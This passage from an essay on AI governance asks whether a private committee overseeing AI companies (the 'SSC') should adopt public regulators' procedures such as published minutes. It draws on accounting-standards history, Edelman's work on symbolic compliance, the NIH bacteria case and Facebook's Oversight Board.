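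Daugirdas describes how states regained some control over one private board, which writes accounting standards. Accountants' associations from ten countries founded it, and by 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. As more countries gave the standards legal force, critics objected that the board heard too little from people outside business. It later came under a monitoring board that states control. Governments could insist on this because the standards had legal force only in countries that adopted them. The SSC's decisions, by contrast, take effect without any government adopting them.

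Critics of this approach fear that the borrowed procedures will make a private body look legitimate without giving anyone control over it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman described how this can happen in *Working Law* (2016). American employers responded to civil rights laws by writing anti-discrimination policies and setting up complaint procedures, some of which did little for employees. Judges came to treat the existence of these procedures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. A mission board that published minutes and invited comments could similarly persuade legislators that AI companies did not need a regulator.

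Those who want private boards to borrow public regulators' procedures can answer that even a procedure followed insincerely leaves evidence. In the case about engineered bacteria, a single sentence in the minutes helped show that NIH had not examined what would happen if the bacteria spread. The Oversight Board's published decision showed that Facebook had refused to answer questions. While the SSC's records stay private, outsiders cannot check them for similar omissions.

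The reply is right about evidence, but Jeremy Rifkin's lawyers also had a court that could stop the experiment, whereas Facebook's critics had nobody who could make the company answer the seven questions. A duty to publish would be worth imposing on the SSC even without a regulator, but it would be far more effective if an attorney general could ask a court to delay a release until the committee had given its reasons.
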